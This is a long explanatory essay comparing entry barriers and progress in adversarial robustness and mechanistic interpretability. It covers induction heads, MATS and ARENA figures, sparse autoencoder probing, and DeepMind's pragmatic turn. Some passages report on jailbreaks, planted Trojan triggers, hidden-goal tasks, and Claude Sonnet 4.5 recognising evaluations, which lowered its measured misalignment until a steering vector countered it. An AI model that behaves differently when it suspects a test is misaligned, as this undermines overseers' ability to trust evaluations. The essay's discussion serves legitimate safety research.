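It seems more likely that developers stopped sending models to RobustBench than that the maintainers left a long queue of submissions waiting. At the end of August 2025 the project had six open issues, a figure that on GitHub includes proposed changes to the code. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded the last change to the code on 31 March 2025, after several of the team had begun publishing on language models. The project's website code still includes an invitation to contribute. The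 maintainers may have added to the drop in submissions by no longer promoting the leaderboard or looking for new entries. The news section that Ecosyste.ms reproduces from the project's front page begins with items from May 2022.

Interest in the datasets themselves may have faded. According to Bunzel, the best accuracy of conventional models on unaltered images did not rise between 2020 and 2024 on CIFAR-10, or between 2022 and 2024 on ImageNet. This is weak evidence of fading interest in CIFAR-10, because the best model had hardly any room left to improve. It is stronger evidence for ImageNet, though mislabelled test images may limit scores there.

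Rising costs and falling interest could each have kept the CIFAR-10 record where it is since 2024. Falling interest probably also adds to the effect of cost, because a team is less likely to pay for a very large training run when fewer colleagues care about the result. Repeating Bartoldson and colleagues' method with ten times the computation could test the role of cost, and their formula predicts a score of about 76%. If a new model reached that score, the record would have lasted partly because nobody had paid for a training run that large.

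## Why did interpretability look more open to newcomers?

Between 2020 and 2023, a newcomer to mechanistic interpretability could run experiments on a free GPU, choose from a public list of unsolved problems and hope to finish an easy one within two weeks. A newcomer to robustness needed more computation and had many earlier results to beat. But interpretability had no shared measure of progress, so it was hard to tell whether the field was stalling.

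### An invitation to study neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying neural networks much as early biologists studied cells. The team, at OpenAI, examined single neurons and the connections between them in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They used the word "circuit" for a group of linked neurons that carries out a recognisable computation.

Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. They tested this claim in seven ways. When they gradually rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set the connection weights by hand, based on their account of how the circuit worked, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

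This work required more patience than computation. The team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, but they used an existing network. They wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", and invited readers to join the project in an open online chat group.

### Induction heads

The next important result was about language models, most of which are transformers. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Their attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and their other main components, MLP layers, process each token separately.

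In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made the problem easier by studying models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand. In the two-layer models, they found attention heads that they named induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

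A follow-up paper from the same company, Anthropic, illustrates this with the opening of a Harry Potter book. The model splits "The Dursleys" into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has appeared once and the model has just read "urs" for the second time.

1. A head in the first layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of the earlier "leys" therefore also holds the information that "urs" came just before.
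2. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current "urs" with this copied information and finds a match at the earlier "leys".
3. It copies "leys" forward, which raises the probability that the model predicts "leys" next.

The same mechanism can cause errors. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, the model wrongly expects "Mrs Dursley", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

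The mechanism needs two layers because of how attention works. How much a head at position i draws on an earlier position j depends on a score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the two positions, and W is a learned matrix. In the first layer, xⱼ describes only the token at position j, so the score cannot depend on the token before it. In the second layer, xⱼ also includes what the first-layer head copied there.

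### How researchers tested the explanation

The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), examined whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. It measured this ability by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training. In models with at least two layers, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Because loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 (e^0.4) times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Neither change happened in the one-layer model.

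Something else could have caused both changes, so Olsson and colleagues intervened directly. First, they altered the network so that a single layer could form an induction head. They did this by changing the "key" kⱼ, the vector that attention uses to match position j:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1. If s is 0.3, 70% of the new key comes from the previous token, so a head can match on that token without using an earlier layer. If induction heads cause in-context learning, one-layer models should acquire it with this change. They did, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

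Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

The evidence was weaker for the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The team did not remove heads from them, so it had mainly correlations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later used removal experiments to compare induction heads with "function vector" heads, which represent the task shared by the examples in a prompt. It concluded that function vector heads are the ones that drive in-context learning. The original mechanism still holds for the small models, but the broader hypothesis now looks doubtful.

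Researchers have also continued to study small versions of the problem. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and a minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible parameters, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text.

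### What did the result cost to compute?

The two-layer model without MLP layers has about 5 million parameters in its attention layers and 50 million in the final step that assigns a probability to every possible token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and comparing positions in long texts adds somewhat more. Training on the 10 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues used therefore takes roughly 4 to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

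That is about 1/300 of the computation behind the CIFAR-10 robustness record. At the processor speeds used earlier to estimate the length of that run, a single H100 could train the two-layer model in three hours to two days. A student could stop sooner, because induction heads formed within the first 1 to 3 billion tokens.

The whole project was far larger, covering 34 models and more than 50,000 removals of attention heads, and it depended on Anthropic's large models and software. Checking and extending the work was much easier, and Olsson and colleagues published comments from two outside researchers who had done so.

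One was Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam. He applied the paper's test for induction heads to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of models that anyone can download. He found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards, and built an interactive page where others could view them. He did not have to train the models, and the research group EleutherAI provided the computing resources.

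The other was Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who tested how completely the simple explanation described the heads. Removing a head makes a model's predictions worse. Scherlis replaced the head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. For the first-layer head, always attending to the previous token restored 99%. For the induction head, a simple matching rule restored about 65%, and also matching on pairs of tokens restored another 10%. That left about a quarter of the induction head's effect for the next researcher to explain.

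### Guides, problem lists and courses

Neel Nanda co-wrote both Anthropic papers, then worked independently for a time and produced much of the material that brought people into the field. He told Filan (2023), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he did interpretability partly because "it's just really fun", though he also thought it was very important.

In late 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems. He promoted it in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, whose main message was that "there's just a lot of stuff you can mess around with". One problem was to explain from the weights how a single understandable neuron in a one-layer language model works. As far as Nanda knew, nobody had done this.

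He graded the problems from A to D by difficulty. He guessed that a beginner who had learned the basics could solve an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a B problem would take at least several weeks. A C problem could fill an internship of two to three months, and a D problem was an ambitious project that still needed planning. Another enthusiast made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* to help people sort the problems by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work.

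Nanda's guides tried to make interpretability less intimidating. Nanda and Smith wrote that "people wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". When a reader asked how long the preparation would take, Nanda gave rough guesses that add up to between 35 and 100 hours, and stressed how uncertain they were. Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* told hackathon participants how to get to "maybe doing something useful" in a weekend.

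The hackathon guide told people to copy Nanda's demonstration into an online notebook with a free GPU and start writing code. The demonstration used TransformerLens, his free software for examining and altering the internal values of language models like GPT-2. A free notebook could handle models of up to about 300 million parameters. Simple experiments on small models took minutes, so a student could test many ideas in a day.

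Courses and mentoring programmes also helped newcomers. ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research, has exercises with worked solutions, including building a small transformer from scratch. MATS provided mentors, including Nanda. A comment under his later guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, lists PIBBSS, Pivotal and LASR Labs as other programmes that include interpretability.

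Most of these claims about low barriers came from people who wanted the field to grow. Nanda described the barrier to starting research as low, but he also warned that important original research is very hard, especially for someone on a first project without a good mentor. Many of the easiest problems were closer to exercises than to discoveries, and he suggested that beginners aim to learn and enjoy themselves.

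### Three months in each field

The table compares the fields for a student who can program and knows some machine learning. The robustness column is for a student who wants to improve image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

| | Adversarial robustness | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | A few hours on a gaming GPU for a basic model, days or weeks on a data-centre GPU for a strong one | A free online notebook for small models |
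| Prior results to beat | Dozens of published models, the best from teams with far more computation | Few or none on many of the listed problems |
| How success is judged | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then under adaptive attacks | Whether the explanation survives experiments, in the view of other researchers |
| Time to a first result | An afternoon to reproduce a basic defence, much longer to improve on a good one | Minutes for an experiment, days to two weeks for an easy problem |
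| Mentoring | Mostly university supervisors | University supervisors, MATS and similar programmes, online groups |

Interpretability comes out ahead on most rows, but a student's first result there is less valuable than one in adversarial robustness. A student who beats a strong published defence has done better than people who were trying hard to achieve the same thing, while one who explains a single head in a small model may have answered a question nobody else had asked.

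Robustness also offers projects that require little training. RobustBench lets anyone download its models, so a student can study why some resist attacks better than others, or try to break a new defence. A beginner would take longer than Carlini to break such a defence, but would know at once whether the attack had worked.

This quick feedback was the main advantage of robustness for a beginner. If a stronger attack lowers the score of a student's defence from 60% to 20%, the defence is clearly weaker than it seemed. Interpretability has no equally simple check. Nanda thought that the most common mistake among junior researchers was to propose an elaborate explanation for something that had a simple one. A careful student can look for that mistake by changing the prompt or removing parts of the model, but has to think of the right test first.

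Students of robustness also learn worst-case testing, which means looking for an input that makes a claim fail instead of checking that the claim holds on average. The RobustBench researchers who later built JailbreakBench applied the same skill to language models. Interpretability researchers need it too, because an explanation that fits a hundred typical sentences may fail on an unusual one.

### Did "open" partly mean "unmeasured"?

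RobustBench made the slow progress of 2021 and 2022 easy to see, but interpretability had no comparable record. Its researchers could have described a new circuit every month without getting any closer to explaining a whole model, and no published curve would have shown the lack of progress. Interpretability may therefore have looked more open partly because nobody could measure how fast it was advancing.

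Olah and colleagues, leading interpretability researchers, wrote in 2020 that the field had no agreement on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. They quoted Ian Goodfellow, known for his early work on adversarial examples: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT and one of the main critics, argued that interpretability had produced many papers but few tools that engineers used on real problems. Filan (2023) interviewed him about how to tell whether the field was making meaningful progress, and about a benchmark he had helped develop. The benchmark tests whether interpretability tools can help find Trojans, which are hidden triggers that researchers plant in a network.

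For example, a researcher might train a classifier to answer "frog" whenever a photograph contains a small yellow star. Someone who doesn't know this then uses an interpretability tool to look for the trigger. Because the researcher planted the star, there is a known right answer. If one tool helps people find eight of ten such triggers and another helps them find two, the first is better at this task. A good score would not show that a tool can explain behaviour nobody planted, which is usually harder to do.

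Olah has been the most prominent defender of the opposite view, that a young science has to explore before it can choose good measures. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability with early microscopy. By their account, scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology even though it was qualitative.

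Olah and Jermyn developed the argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* with examples of discoveries that came before useful measurements. Biologists discovered cells long before doctors could use white blood cell counts in cancer research. Chemists saw spectral lines, the colours of light that each element gives off, well before Niels Bohr used them to explain how electrons are arranged in atoms. A benchmark chosen before such discoveries might have measured the wrong thing.

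These examples all come from sciences that succeeded. A field that made no progress could also have spent decades collecting interesting drawings, so the comparison shows that a field can progress without measurement, but not that interpretability was progressing.

Olah and colleagues argued more convincingly that researchers can test claims about individual circuits even without a benchmark for the whole field. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are changed. The work on induction heads met this standard because its theory predicted that altered one-layer models would learn in context, and that prediction could have been wrong. Scherlis measured how well the explanation fitted and got 65%, but this figure was for one kind of head in one kind of model, and nobody could compare it with another student's result to see whether the field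 had progressed.

People still disagree about how much progress interpretability has made. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that the field's success stories were multiplying quickly, but that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. A shared score might have narrowed that disagreement, though in robustness basic questions remained unanswered even with reliable scores.

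## How many newcomers chose interpretability, and did its frontier stay open?

Interpretability seems to have attracted far more newcomers to AI safety than robustness did. In three rounds of the MATS mentoring programme from 2023 to early 2025, interpretability made up between a fifth and a half of the work, while MATS did not count robustness separately. Interpretability still had open questions, but in 2025 one of its leading teams found that the field's most popular tool did worse than a much simpler method. By the end of the year, the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

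### Newcomers at MATS and ARENA

In summer 2023, a fifth of the final projects at MATS were on mechanistic interpretability and a third were on evaluations or demonstrations. Interpretability was more common the next winter, when MATS had 63 participants. According to MATS, 52% of the participants' final talks were about interpretability, and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability in particular.

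MATS thought this was too much. It had about 60 places in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors could shift the field's balance. It planned to take fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability and more in evaluations, oversight and control (ways to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned).

By winter 2024–25 the interpretability share was down to 23% of participants. The table uses figures from MATS for that round.

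| Research area | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |

MATS accepted 29% of the interpretability researchers who offered to be mentors, compared with 61% in oversight and control and 57% in evaluations. Half of the 12 advisers who rated the mentors worked on interpretability, so hostility from other fields is unlikely to explain the lower rate. The fall from 52% to 23% partly reflects a change from counting by the subject of a talk to counting by the mentor's area. It also reflects what MATS chose to support, so it is poor evidence that newcomers had lost interest.

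Applications are a better guide to what newcomers want. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 804 got far enough to choose mentors. The next table, based on MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, groups their choices by subject. Applicants could choose more than one. The figures leave out Neel Nanda, who selects his participants separately.

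| Subject | Groups of mentors | Applicants | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |

Of the 804 applicants, three quarters applied to at least one of the eight interpretability groups. That is a large share for so few groups, but evaluations and control each attracted slightly more people, so interpretability was by then one of three popular subjects. Robustness had no category of its own. One mentor who lists robustness alongside security and capability evaluations appears under evaluations.

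Getting into interpretability this way took more mathematics than getting into the other subjects. Among applicants with otherwise equal scores, those whose maths score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of making an interpretability shortlist (e^1.16 ≈ 3.2). The maths score made little difference in evaluations or control. The exact figure is uncertain because only 41 people were shortlisted. Getting into a selective programme is also harder than starting a project alone, which Nanda's guides had encouraged people to do.

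Applications to the ARENA engineering course have grown quickly too. ARENA reports 571 for the round that ended in June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous round and about 280 and 330 for the two before that. People apply to the whole course, so these numbers do not show which subject they prefer. But the course steers them toward interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations by spending a week on each. It spends no week on robustness, so participants do not get similar practice in attacking image classifiers. The 26 people who finished in June rated their confidence in identifying circuits at 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.9 after it.

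### Staff numbers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the full-time technical safety staff at each organisation. The ten organisations it classes under interpretability have 122 people, about 20% of a total of 604. Six of the ten opened in 2024. Robustness is in a miscellaneous category with jailbreaks, scalable oversight and other subjects, so it has no comparable figure.

The 122 is a rough number. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as working on interpretability and none of Google DeepMind's 30, although DeepMind has an interpretability team. The estimates come from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and some guesswork, and several readers thought the totals were too low.

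These figures cover only people and organisations that identify with AI safety. A doctoral student who joins a university group to study attacks on object detectors would probably not be counted. Researchers publish nearly 3,000 papers a year on adversarial examples, so there must be many such students. Robustness may therefore have recruited more people overall, even though interpretability was the more common choice within AI safety.

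The counts also omit newcomers' reasons, so they do not distinguish those who rejected robustness because progress had slowed from those who never considered it because the courses and mentors were in other subjects.

### Did too many people choose interpretability?

Readers of MATS's reports disagreed about this. One commenter on the summer 2023 figures thought that a fifth for mechanistic interpretability and a third for evaluations did not seem high, given the value of both subjects. A reader of the next report argued that participants' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process", and that MATS could change them by selecting differently.

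The 2023 forum post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* argued for more work on robustness because people might use AI to carry out cyberattacks or obtain biological weapons. Jailbreaks could still get harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama, and better robustness would make such jailbreaks harder.

In the discussion that followed, the writer worried that AI safety research concentrated on a few subjects, mainly mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, often with help from other AI systems. The writer hoped to see 10,000 people in AI safety later in the decade and doubted that those few subjects could absorb them. Even so, the writer did not think robustness should make up more than 5% or 10% of the research by safety-focused people.

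One commenter on *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* agreed with almost all of it but thought it underrated other defences. The commenter argued that when people use a model through a company's servers, the company can prevent catastrophic misuse even if the model is no more resistant to attacks than those of the time.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a different reason to work on robustness. Many plans for aligning AI use one model to train or check another. For example, developers may train a "reward model" to score answers as people would, then train the main model to get high scores. If some bad answers fool the reward model, training pushes the main model towards them, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. FAR.AI's researchers judged this risk to be high for reward models and scalable oversight, and low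 to medium for auditing tools, which include methods for looking inside a model.

By this argument, robustness matters a great deal for scalable oversight, one of the two subjects the forum writer considered crowded, and less for interpretability. But both arguments are about robustness in language models and the systems that train them. If more newcomers had followed this advice, few would have worked on small pixel changes, so the CIFAR-10 record would probably look much the same.

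### Sparse autoencoders

By 2024 much of the effort in interpretability was going into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature represents something a person can recognise. It works in two steps:

f = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the model's internal values at one token, f is the strength of each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. The function σ sets weak features to zero, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

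‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features that are not zero)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Google DeepMind trained some autoencoders with about 131,000 features.

Researchers compared designs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active features, and new designs kept lowering this error. Lower error did not show whether the features were the right ones, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses.

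In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means "harmful".

They expected an autoencoder to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts because a linear probe uses thousands of values and might pick up coincidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that relied on one or a few of the autoencoder's features, such as a feature for violence, should be less likely to do this.

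To test this, they trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tried them on 3,850 new prompts of different kinds. The new prompts included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not properly fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it did well on prompts like its training examples, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The gap was small in some versions of the test, but the team had predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

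Smith and colleagues then checked whether the autoencoder was losing information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed values x̂ scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original x. After they trained the autoencoder further on chat data, the gap was still 0.039. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the model's information about harmful intent.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its features separated the training examples very well and seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues before the final comparison. That also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understated the autoencoder's value.

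Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse on average than simple logistic regression in every setting they tried. Simple methods could also find spurious correlations in datasets. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the one by Smith and colleagues, so the two are not independent. But Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other groups on detecting deception, steering a model's behaviour and making a model forget what it has learned.

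*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers behind the second study "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. Similarly, many image defences had looked good because they were tested against weak attacks.

Smith and colleagues could not tell what explained the failure. Harmful intent may be a vague mixture of many ideas, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it. Or the model may have a clear concept of it that current autoencoders miss but a better design could find. They stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in them, but they did not call the method useless.

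### Giving up on the whole network

Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, had already lowered his hopes by July 2025. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer models completely, but that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

At the end of 2025 the whole team announced the change in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. It listed several obstacles:

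- Sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret.
- Besides some clear structure, networks have a long tail of messy rules that also affect how well they perform.

The team now starts from a practical safety problem and uses whatever method works, including methods that do not look inside the model at all. Its main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%, but partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers built a "steering vector" to counteract this. In its simplest form, the method is

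v = h(test) − h(ordinary) and h′ = h − k·v

h(test) and h(ordinary) are the model's internal values for two prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test. Their difference, v, roughly represents the idea of being tested. Subtracting some multiple k of it while the model runs makes the model less likely to act as though someone is testing it. With the vector subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour was about 8%.

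The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. However, v might also partly represent the idea of misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. DeepMind's researchers thought this unlikely but important to check.

They want every project to have a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether the work is making progress. For instance, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover it. This is similar to Casper's earlier benchmark with planted triggers.

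The team acknowledges that Goodhart's law, the basis of Zhanhao Hu's complaint about robust accuracy, also applies to proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector might score well by catching only models that openly write that they should lie.

### Replies, and what remained open

A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. DeepMind's researchers disagreed among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they thought that some people should do it and that too many already did because they enjoy it.

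When asked whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded, they found it hard to tell. They had the impression that most people in the field preferred basic science, but few may have been trying to explain an entire network. The complaint about crowding is therefore better supported for interpretability in general than for attempts to explain entire networks.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, argues that the new approach could push out the search for understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but researchers then compare the result with methods that don't require it. Work survives if it wins that comparison, even if it explains little. The warning is fair for explanations whose value takes years to appear. But researchers had for some time judged sparse autoencoders by measures that did not depend on usefulness, and those measures had not settled whether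 the features were real.

Interpretability still had many open questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together more than twenty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and other groups, including both Nanda and Casper. The problems it lists include the flaws of sparse autoencoders. Even very small models can be hard to explain. A forum post from January 2026 presented AlgZoo, a collection of still uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, which a student could run on almost any computer.

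Newcomers who follow DeepMind's advice would now study large models that reason at length and use tools, because the team thinks the most important behaviour appears there. These models are far too big to run in a free notebook. But the team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and a student can do some of that without access to the model's internal values.

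### Two different slowdowns

| | Robustness on CIFAR-10 | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Robust accuracy under the strongest known attacks | Reconstruction error at a given number of active features |
| What happened to it | It hardly improved from late 2020 to early 2023, or after 2024 | It kept improving |
| How researchers noticed a problem | The leaderboard record stopped rising | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks |
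| What they did | Many later moved to language models | DeepMind's team changed its goals |

The problem with sparse autoencoders was harder to see than a flat leaderboard, because the usual measure kept improving while it remained unclear how that measure related to the real goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that in the first six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, they learned little about whether the method could do what they hoped. They think they would have found out much sooner with practical tests.

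Once they ran such tests, they reacted quickly. The decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority came less than two years after Anthropic's paper. Image researchers had a reliable score from 2020, but they could use it only to see that progress was slow, not to decide whether to stop. A team that expected more data or computation to help had good reason to continue, and in 2023 that expectation proved correct.

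The two responses were more alike than they look, because both groups applied existing skills to new problems. The RobustBench researchers took their skill at testing defences and applied it to language models, and DeepMind's team applied its skill at examining models to practical safety problems. The RobustBench researchers moved to what most people would call another subject, while DeepMind's team kept the name "interpretability" and widened its meaning. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) already lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a research area.

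This makes later entry figures harder to interpret. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS participants, and MATS now describes his group as taking the pragmatic approach, which may or may not involve looking inside a model. Someone who joins the group in 2026 would still count as a newcomer to interpretability, even if they never try to reverse-engineer a network.
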